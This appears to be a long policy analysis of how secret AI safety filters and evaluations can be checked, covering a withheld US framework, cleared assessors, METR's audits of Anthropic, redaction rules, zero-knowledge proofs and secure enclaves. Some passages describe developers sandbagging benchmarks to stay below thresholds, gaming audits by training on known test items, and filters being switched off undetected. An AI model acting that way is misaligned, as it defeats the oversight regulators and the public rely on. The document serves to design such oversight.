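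Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers got access, without oversight from Congress or the public. More than two dozen organizations from the left and right also called for the framework to be published, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

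The government first produced 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages disclosed little beyond the involvement of two White House technology officials. In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories, including the framework's text, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal basis.

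On October 30, officials refused to release any of the 30 records they had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index they provided. The index lists the seven-page framework, dated July 31, a seven-page draft executive order, and 28 messages to AI companies, totaling 46 pages, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

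### The case for secrecy and the objections

Officials wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". They also cited commercial secrecy, the confidentiality of advice to the president, and a law that protects shared cybersecurity information. They said the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes.

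Some of this is persuasive. A list of organizations with early access to powerful hacking tools would help anyone who wanted to steal those tools. The benchmark's tasks also need protection, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold.

The argument is much weaker for the framework itself. The national security exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified, yet in August the framework was reportedly unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the August description may have been too simple. Officials also said they could not separate out any part of the seven pages for release, which is hard to believe. The order had already disclosed the 30-day window, the NSA's role and the outline of the partner program, and the framework presumably repeats some of that. Bot Mutiny found no court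 ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed in early November.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack should stay secret. It objects to hiding the rest, such as the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria. Cato argues that a secret evaluation fails at its main purpose, which is to give people a second opinion on a company's claims, and that it leaves them free to suspect the company won approval through political connections.

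Cato is right about definitions and procedure. The government could publish who decides, what kinds of ability count, how a developer can appeal and how often models cross the threshold, without revealing any test tasks. Its demand for the criteria is harder to meet in full, because criteria precise enough to predict every decision might also help a developer stay just below the threshold. Safety filters would suit the same division, with definitions and procedure published and the most precise criteria withheld.

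Publishing the procedure wouldn't show whether the NSA applies its secret threshold correctly. For that, someone else with a clearance has to check.

### Separate assessors with clearances

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes such a check. Its main criticism is that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These organizations work for the government under long-term contracts. The paper names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a national security center run by the nonprofit MITRE.

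The centers already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the AI developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Another step would take time and resources, but according to the proposal this would be manageable because the centers already work under Defense Department contracts. Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does, so that a water utility, for example, could find out whether it qualifies.

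An assessor of this kind could catch technical errors that the NSA missed, such as a benchmark that underestimates a model because the testers gave it poor tools. But it would be less independent of the government, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. The proposal presents the centers' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would help the assessments get started, but a center might hesitate to embarrass an important client. Sending the assessments directly to Congress would reduce that problem.

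The public would also gain little if the assessors reported only to the agencies. With each assessment, the assessors could publish a short unclassified statement on whether they agreed with the NSA's decision and whether they had seen everything they asked for. A similar arrangement could work for filters, including the nuclear one, for which NNSA both wrote the indicators and confirmed the results.

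Foreign testers such as AISI could provide another check, since they don't answer to Washington. But *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models, and the public would lose its best source of government findings about their filters.

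## Independent auditors and what they can publish

Government testers can be too involved with the criteria to judge them impartially, as NNSA may be with the nuclear filter. An independent auditor, who works for neither the government nor the company, reads the confidential material and publishes a conclusion that others can use without seeing that material. Shareholders rely on accountants in much the same way, since few shareholders ever look at a company's invoices.

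*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system for the leading AI companies. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the proposal. But they are right that companies can't earn trust just by publishing more when some of the evidence has to stay confidential.

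### Levels of assurance and kinds of access

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so any audit of a secret filter currently depends partly on the company's honesty.

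Auditors' conclusions also depend on the access they are given. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to words, and white-box access is complete, including the ability to retrain the model. The paper's three access levels pair these with minimal, substantial and comprehensive information. Time ranges from less than a week before release to more than 20 working days. The testing organization Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

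Charnock and colleagues wrote about tests of dangerous abilities. In an audit of a secret filter, information about the filter matters more than access to its internals, because an auditor who can inspect every number inside the classifier but hasn't read the criteria can't tell which blocks are mistakes.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
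| Queries only | How often the filter blocks the auditor's own harmless and dangerous questions | Whether a block or a miss follows the criteria |
| Queries and criteria | Error rates under the criteria, and topics the criteria omit | How the filter treats real requests, and where it runs |
| Queries, criteria and traffic logs | The share of traffic the filter reads, its false flags in real use, and an estimate of its misses | Traffic missing from the logs, and dangers that no expert thought of |

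An auditor who can only send queries is in the same position as RefusalBench and BioTIER. Having the criteria as well puts an auditor in much the same position as the government testers.

Auditors can use logs to detect a filter that isn't running. Anthropic left its biology filters off for conversations with contractors for eleven months. The Next Web put the number of these conversations at 133 million. An auditor sending test questions through an ordinary account would probably have found the filters working normally, but comparing the number of conversations with the number of classifier decisions would have exposed the problem in the first month.

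Logs that include the classifier's scores also make misses easier to find. In the earlier example of a million nuclear conversations, reviewers sampling unflagged ones at random would read about 190,000 before finding one of the five misses. Suppose four of the five are among the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Reviewers who start there would find an average of one miss per 2,500 conversations. The scores wouldn't help them find the fifth, which may be the most important because a dangerous conversation with a low score suggests the classifier has a blind spot.

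Reading logs intrudes on users' privacy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarize material too sensitive to share directly, but a summarizing model from the same company might miss the same things as the filter.

Deep access also creates another place from which someone could steal the criteria. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with access to a safety classifier learn about its weaknesses, and suggest precautions such as on-site reading rooms and accounts that expire. Attackers have already targeted METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. In February 2026, METR explained that it uses six confidentiality levels and refers to its most sensitive projects by codename. The next month, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, others tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR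 reported in August 2026 that it believed nobody had reached sensitive information in either incident. An auditor of weapons-related criteria would do better to read them on the owner's premises and keep no copy.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an auditor can tell the public. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Although the claim wasn't about filters, the reviewers, like a filter's auditor, were assessing evidence that the public could not see in full.

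The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report in 2025, it also had a critical internal review by Anthropic's staff, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. METR still had to assume that many of the company's answers were given in good faith.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

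The reviewers' most useful finding came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They couldn't show readers the examples, but they could report this conclusion. Similarly, a filter's auditor could tell the public that the unpublished test results were worse than the published ones. However, Anthropic had also chosen what went into the internal version, so the reviewers couldn't know how typical the examples were.

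METR then got much deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

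Anthropic removed nothing from the lightweight October review. Reviews with deeper access will often be redacted more, because the extra material is what a company most wants to protect.

Even so, METR could tell readers something Anthropic had not. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speedup as "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A filter's developer could mislead readers just as easily by reporting a miss rate of "under 5 percent" when the measured rate was 4.9 percent and the uncertainty range extended well above 5.

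### What a bare conclusion is worth

A reader who can't see the evidence has to judge the auditor instead. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a filter is adequate, and an auditor then approves it. If this auditor approves 90 percent of adequate filters and 30 percent of inadequate ones, the chance rises to

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 87.5 percent

If the auditor approves 70 percent of inadequate filters, its approval raises the probability that a filter is adequate to only 75 percent, so the approval is hardly worth publishing.

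METR's verdicts alone don't show how strict it is, because it has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its criticisms are better evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and said it would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had had only the company's evidence. It agreed because of other information, including its own tests. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

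Readers also need to know whether the missing evidence matters to the auditor's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Any auditor of a filter could provide a similar one-sentence statement.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can say no

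METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR therefore has no fees at stake, but it could lose its access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of them have "strong social ties" to AI company employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

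Gyges goes too far in dismissing METR entirely, since the October review made unwelcome information about Anthropic's monitoring public. The objection about revocable access is harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and companies, and standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. They also want a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Such a body would protect readers against lenient auditors, but strict auditors would still need a guarantee of access.

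Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but didn't. A right of veto still weakens the reviews that appear, because readers can't know whether others were suppressed. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

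These terms are much better, but the November reports don't yet show how well they work. Anthropic could still redact anything non-public from those reports, presumably because METR had begun the work in August.

Access of this kind would also let auditors choose their own samples. If the company picks 300 conversations for them, even a perfect count of the errors applies only to those 300.

When the criteria are classified, the government decides which auditors get a clearance, so the agency that wrote the criteria may influence who checks them. But not every auditor needs a clearance. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on site. Cleared physicists could label the test questions while uncleared auditors check the sampling and arithmetic.

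AI companies prefer to keep more control. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, which represents them, supports outside assessment "where appropriate", with developers choosing when it happens and how deep it goes. The Forum says this should complement internal work, never replace it. It describes three uses: confirming a developer's tests, trying different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. It considers outsiders particularly helpful in classified areas. That is sensible advice for a company that wants help, but experts who help build a filter are poorly placed to audit it afterward. The Forum also notes that documents describe the intended design rather than what runs, which is a good reason to give auditors the logs.

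### Redaction rules in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

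A developer could hide most details of a filter as trade secrets under SB 53. It must keep the full text, which provides some accountability because investigators could later compare it with the published version. But the law doesn't require an independent audit, and the developer doesn't have to say whether its conclusions depend on what it removed.

Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act, agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed model report. If a public version is needed, they can publish a summary that leaves out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive business information. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, except when a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified. Evaluators must get "appropriate" access, but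 Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the term. They think their three access levels fit the Code's references to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes.

European officials can therefore read material that the public can't. This access wouldn't help with a filter based on classified American weapons data, because a company could not lawfully send that data to Brussels.

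### A specimen audit statement

An auditor could publish a statement like the one below without revealing any criteria. The filter and figures are invented, and the ranges in parentheses are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Auditors | Two weapons physicists with clearances, neither of whom worked on the criteria, two machine-learning engineers and a statistician. The developer paid them nothing. |
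| Date and version | The team tested version 4.2 from November 2 to 20, 2026. The findings lapse when the developer changes the filter or its criteria, and in any case on May 20, 2027. |
| Access | The full criteria, the filter's scores, and traffic logs for August to October. The auditors chose every sample. |
| Dangerous prompts | The physicists wrote 400 prompts, 16 on each of 25 topics. The filter missed 40, or 10.0 percent (7.4 to 13.3). |
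| Gaps in the criteria | The criteria omit two topics, T1 and T2, which account for 26 of the misses. On the other 23 topics, the filter missed 14 of 368 prompts, or 3.8 percent (2.3 to 6.3). |
| Legitimate prompts | The criteria permit 2,960 of the 3,000 prompts tested. The filter blocked 15 of these, a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent (0.3 to 0.8). It also blocked 38 of the 40 that the criteria restrict, so overreach was 1.8 percent (1.4 to 2.3). |
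| Operation | The filter read 97 percent of logged conversations. One product bypassed it. The developer reports a repair, which the auditors have not checked. |
| Redactions | The developer removed four passages: the names of T1 and T2, one threshold, and one weakness. The auditors accept all four, the last only until the developer fixes the weakness. |
| Disagreements | The developer considers T2 harmless and will not add it. One of the two physicists agrees. |
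| Conclusion | The filter enforces its criteria well, but they omit at least one topic that both physicists consider dangerous. |

If a developer published only the 3.8 percent, the figure would be accurate but would leave out nearly two-thirds of the misses. The intervals are probably too narrow, because 16 prompts on one topic resemble each other. If the auditors published the number of gaps, attackers would learn that gaps exist, but not where to look. The auditors could reasonably delay publishing that number for a few weeks while the developer adds T1.

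## Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

Readers of an audit statement have to trust that the auditors counted the filter's misses correctly and that the developer gave the auditors the same filter it runs for customers. Cryptography can remove the need to trust the count and reduce the need to trust the developer. Someone who has a filter and a set of test items can publish a proof that the filter missed at most a certain number of the items, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the filter or the items.

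### Commitments and proofs

The owner of a file commits to it by adding a long random string, putting both through a cryptographic hash function and publishing the result. This commitment is "hiding" because it reveals nothing about the file, and "binding" because the owner can't later pass off a different file as the original. An attacker can test likely answers against a plain hash, as with Bricman's hashmarks, but the random string prevents this because the attacker can't guess it.

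In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is color-blind, that two balls have different colors. Ben hides the balls behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know what color either ball is.

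Such proofs have three properties:

- Completeness: an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement.
- Soundness: a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

Proofs about AI models usually don't require the prover and verifier to interact. The prover calculates the verifier's questions from a hash of the earlier parts of the proof, so it can't pick easy ones, and publishes the whole proof as one file. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a zk-SNARK.

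### From a filter test to a proof

A proof of a filter's test results takes seven steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the filter's parameters (the numbers set by training) and its threshold.
2. An authority, such as a weapons agency, collects and labels *n* dangerous test items and publishes a commitment to each.
3. The prover runs the filter on every item and records the scores.
4. The prover writes the claim "this filter misses at most *k* of these *n* items" as a circuit, which is a long list of additions and multiplications.
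5. Software produces a proof that the prover holds a filter and items that match the commitments and satisfy the circuit.
6. Anyone can check the proof against the commitments and the numbers *k* and *n*.
7. Once the filter is in use, the developer proves that its live decisions come from the committed filter.

A neural network already consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so most of the circuit simply repeats the filter's own calculation. The rest counts the misses. Let the score *s* of each item and the threshold *t* be whole numbers from 0 to *B* − 1. For each item the prover supplies a number *m*, which should be 1 for a miss and 0 for a block. The circuit then checks three things:

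*m* × (1 − *m*) = 0

0 ≤ *s* − *t* + *B* × *m* < *B*

sum of all *m* ≤ *k*

The top line forces *m* to be 0 or 1, and the middle line allows only the correct value. With *B* = 100 and a threshold of 60, an item that scores 45 is a miss. The prover can't hide it by entering *m* = 0, because the result would be −15, which is out of range. Entering *m* = 1 gives 85, which is allowed. If an item scores 80, the prover can't record it as a miss, because *m* = 1 gives 120, which is also out of range, so the prover has to enter *m* = 0, which gives 20.

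The arithmetic in these proofs wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock. Solberg warns in *Sable* (2026) that an equation can hold for wrapped numbers but not for ordinary ones, which would let a prover change the calculation and still pass. The circuit therefore has to check that every number stays within its proper range.

A filter that blocks everything would pass this test with no misses. A useful proof would also include harmless items and show that the filter blocked at most *j* of them. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes a similar protocol for detecting a related abuse, in which a company makes its model look falsely uncertain. The company commits to its model and proves its predictions on reference data, and the protocol alerts an auditor if the calibration error (the mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy) exceeds a public limit.

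The prover could publish the result for each item or only the total. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes both options and notes that revealing only the total takes an extra circuit. The extra circuit is worth adding for a safety filter, because a list of individual misses would show attackers what gets past the filter if the items ever leaked.

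### Who holds the secrets

The prover has to know every secret number in the calculation, so who can produce the proof depends on which parts are secret and from whom.

| Filter | Test items | Who can produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Public | The developer |
| Public | Secret | The authority |
| Secret, held by the developer | Secret, held by the authority | Neither of them alone |

South and colleagues mainly had in mind a secret filter with a public test. This setup suits harmless questions, such as the textbook questions that measure overreach, but not dangerous ones, which nobody should publish.

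If the filter is public, the authority can download it, test it on its own classified network and prove the result. The developer never sees the test items, so it can't train on them. But attackers can also download the filter and practice against it for as long as they like.

The nuclear filter belongs in the last row. Anthropic keeps its classifier private, and NNSA could not share questions that touched on classified facts. A zero-knowledge proof hides secrets from the verifier, but the prover must still know all of them, and no single party does here.

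Secure multiparty computation lets two parties calculate a result from their secrets without showing them to each other. Each party splits its numbers into random-looking shares. For example, the number 7 can become 52 and 55 on a scale that wraps around at 100, since 52 + 55 = 107. One party holds the 52 and the other the 55, and neither can learn anything about the 7 from its share alone. The parties can add hidden numbers by adding their own shares, but they have to exchange disguised messages for each multiplication, and a large language model does billions of multiplications for every token it processes.

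Joint computation also isn't enough by itself, because it convinces only the people who take part. South and colleagues note that these methods protect the inputs but give the public no proof that the calculation was correct. If a developer and an agency announced 38 misses, outsiders would have to trust them, and both may want the filter to look good. One of them could also have used a filter or items other than those in the commitments. The two parties therefore have to produce the proof itself by joint computation, with each contributing its secrets in shares.

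This is possible in principle, but slow. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rates the overhead of joint computation as high and that of computing on encrypted data as very high. South and colleagues cite an earlier scheme that combined encryption with proofs for image classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. The company Belfort runs a language model on encrypted text, but a filter has to read much longer conversations than Belfort's system allows. Its *Current limitations* gives a maximum of 513 tokens per request, including a prompt of at most 128.

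A much easier option would be for the developer to give the authority a copy of the filter. The authority would then hold both secrets and could make an ordinary proof that hid them from everyone else. A company that already lets an agency's staff attack its prototypes might well agree to this. If it won't, a secure enclave can hold both secrets with far less computation, though everyone then has to trust the hardware.

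### What a proof costs

South and colleagues were the first to demonstrate verifiable test results for many kinds of model. Their method took 3.1 seconds to prove one decision by an image classifier with about 20,000 parameters. Proving one output of a language model with 250,000 parameters took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key. At that speed, a test of 1,000 items with one output each would take about a month on one machine, and real filters are probably thousands of times larger.

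Proofs for larger models soon became possible but remained slow. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and that a more general tool from 2025 took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At those speeds, proofs were impractical for commercial use.

Proving times have since fallen sharply. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) reports times for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, a range that probably includes most filters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that a reply came from a particular model. Anthropic and its partners tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove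 which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Solberg's Sable also appeared in November.

| System | Model's parameters | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 | 46 minutes per token |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 13 minutes per pass |
| General tool cited in *DiFR* (2025) | 7 billion | 44 minutes per token |
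| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | 0.125 billion | 16 seconds for 512 tokens |
| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | about 225 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compared published systems and found proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. The developers of each system measured these times themselves, on different hardware, so only the large differences are informative.

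Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a private model's parameters, and recommends Sable for open models. FlashProve hides the parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and that an ordinary processor can check a proof in about 17 seconds.

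Proving a test result is now cheap. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a proving time of 221 to 226 seconds for a batch of 24 requests on one H100, a common AI chip. A test of 1,000 items would need 42 batches, which would take about 2.6 hours and cost roughly $10 at an assumed $4 an hour. These figures are for a model probably much larger than any filter. Establishing a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand would need 30,000 harmless prompts and take a little over three days. Hiding the test items as well as the filter would add time and cost, since FlashProve's user already knows the prompt.

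By default, FlashProve proves only one token per request, which Solberg lists as a limitation. This hardly matters for a filter, which reads a whole text and gives one verdict, though it matters a great deal for a chatbot's reply. The limit of 1,024 tokens per request is more serious for filters, because they also read long conversations and files.

These systems also prove results for a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Ordinary AI chips round numbers in ways that depend on how the software groups the work, so the same request can produce slightly different results, whereas a proof needs exact whole-number arithmetic. The whole-number version of Sable's main test model picked a different next word from the original at 13.7 percent of positions, and Solberg reports 6.8 and 9.4 percent for FlashProve on two sets of text. A filter's verdict would probably change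 less often, because most requests score far from the threshold. Still, the developer should run the whole-number version for its customers so that the proof applies to the filter they use.

Bugs are another risk. FlashProve's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to establish that a reference verifier accepts only the statements covered by its soundness theorem. According to Pogorelec, the prover has not been checked this way, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A faulty prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false result, but it could leak some of the information it is supposed to hide. A leak would be a business loss for a commercial filter but a security breach for classified test items, so an agency would want the prover checked as carefully as the verifier.

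### Checking the filter in daily use

A developer could pass a test with one filter and run another. Proving that every live decision came from the tested filter would prevent this, but it would multiply the cost of running the filter. South and colleagues suggest "predict, then prove", in which the developer answers at once and proves the answer later, possibly only when someone challenges it. If verifiers challenged one decision in 10,000, proving those decisions with FlashProve would add less than 1 percent to the cost of running the filter.

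Random challenges work less well for filters than for chatbots, because two filters give the same verdict on nearly every request. South and colleagues acknowledge that a later proof shows only that the committed model can produce the answer, not that it did so at the time. Suppose a developer switches its filter off, and the committed filter would have blocked one request in 1,000. The developer can truthfully prove that the committed filter allows the other 999. Verifiers would need about 3,000 random challenges for a 95 percent chance of detecting that the filter was off.

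It would help if the developer committed to the filter's exact score for every request as it arrived. A developer that hadn't run the filter would have no correct score to commit to, so any challenge to an unfiltered request would expose it. If 1 percent of traffic bypassed the filter, about 300 challenges would be enough to catch it. The scores should stay hidden because government testers found them useful for refining attacks.

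None of this reveals traffic that never enters the records, so Anthropic could have produced a proof even during the eleven months when its contractor chats went unfiltered. If the company sent every user a receipt containing the commitment, a missing receipt would show that a conversation had bypassed the system.

### What a valid proof leaves open

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can pass a cryptographically sound audit and still perform badly. A provider that knows the test items before it commits to its model can train the model to do well on those items and badly on others. In the experiments, mostly with simple decision trees on public datasets, one model scored over 99 percent on the audit data and under 30 percent on new data of the same kind. The provider didn't need to know the whole test in advance, and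 standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data didn't detect the manipulation.

The proofs in these experiments were valid because they concerned only the audit items. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable. Several of the six allow audits with public datasets, which a provider can obtain before training.

Their remedy is to fix the order of events. The provider commits to the model, then the auditor draws the test at random, and the proof comes last. If the provider learns the test items during the audit, the auditor needs new ones next time. A test that stays hidden from the provider can be reused for longer, which is a good reason for the authority to run it.

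They also calculate how large such a test should be. With 10,000 items and a target error rate of 5 percent, a model at or below the target passes at least 99.9 percent of the time, and one with an error rate above 9 percent fails at least 99.9 percent of the time. That would be a very large test for this field, since BioTIER's fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts by hand. The calculation also assumes that the items are a random sample of what the filter will face. Nobody can draw a random sample of dangerous requests, which are rare and arrive unlabeled, so experts have to write them. The calculated pass and fail rates then apply only to requests like the ones those experts would write.

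The proof can't show whether the experts missed a topic. A commitment fixes the filter's parameters and the test items but isn't tied to the written criteria, and a topic missing from both the criteria and the test doesn't affect the result. Attackers cause a similar problem, because they keep adapting while the test items stay the same. An authority could include attacks that succeeded against older versions of the filter, but later attackers will try different ones.

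### Combining a proof with a check of the labels

Wrong labels are easier to detect, because people with clearances can inspect a sample. Suppose an authority commits separately to each of 1,000 items that it calls dangerous, and a proof shows that the filter missed at most 50. Cleared reviewers who don't work for the authority then choose 100 items at random. The authority shows them those items and the random strings used in the commitments, so the reviewers can confirm that each item matches its commitment. They find that all 100 are dangerous.

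If 3 percent of the labels were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 100 would be about 0.97^100, or 4.8 percent. The reviewers can therefore be about 95 percent confident that at most 30 labels, or 3 percent, are wrong.

Errors on that scale could raise the miss rate only slightly, from 5.0 to 5.2 percent, if the filter blocked all 30 harmless items and all 50 misses were among the 970 dangerous ones. If 30 of the 50 misses were really harmless, the rate would fall to 2.1 percent. Reviewers could use their time better by also checking that the 100 items aren't mostly rewordings of one another.

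An outsider who trusts the reviewers can then conclude that this filter, at this threshold, missed at most about 5 percent of the dangerous items on this list. The outsider doesn't have to trust the developer or the authority about the count. If the 1,000 items were a random sample from a larger collection by the same experts, the miss rate for the whole collection could be as high as about 6.7 percent.

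The combination provides no information about items that aren't on the list. In the earlier example of a filter that covers only 80 percent of the dangerous subject matter, the true miss rate was 24 percent, but a valid proof with correct labels would still show a miss rate of 5 percent. Opening more items from the same list wouldn't reveal the gap. The proof also gives no false-positive rate unless the test included harmless items.

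The result is most useful to people who trust the reviewers' judgment but doubt the company's figures. A foreign government may have no reason to trust reviewers cleared by the US government. It could verify the count, but it would learn only that the filter blocks 95 percent of the items on a list that the US government considers dangerous.

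## Secure hardware that runs an agreed test

A secure enclave can run a weapons agency's test items against a developer's filter without revealing either to the other party. The enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. The two parties agree on a test program, send it the filter and the test items in encrypted form, and get back only the result.

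### How each side checks the machine

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When an enclave starts, the chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it.

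A filter test could then go as follows:

1. The developer and the agency write a program that runs a filter on labeled items, counts the misses and false positives, outputs the two totals and erases everything else. Both sign it.
2. One of them starts the program in an enclave.
3. Each sends the enclave a new random number and gets back an attestation that includes it, which rules out a replay of an old one. Each also builds the program from its source code and checks that the hashes match.
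4. The attestation contains a public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave. The developer uses it to send the filter in encrypted form, and the agency uses it to send the test items.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the totals, with a signed record that ties them to hashes of the program, the filter and the items.

The program should send the totals to both parties, because a developer that received them alone could bury a bad result.

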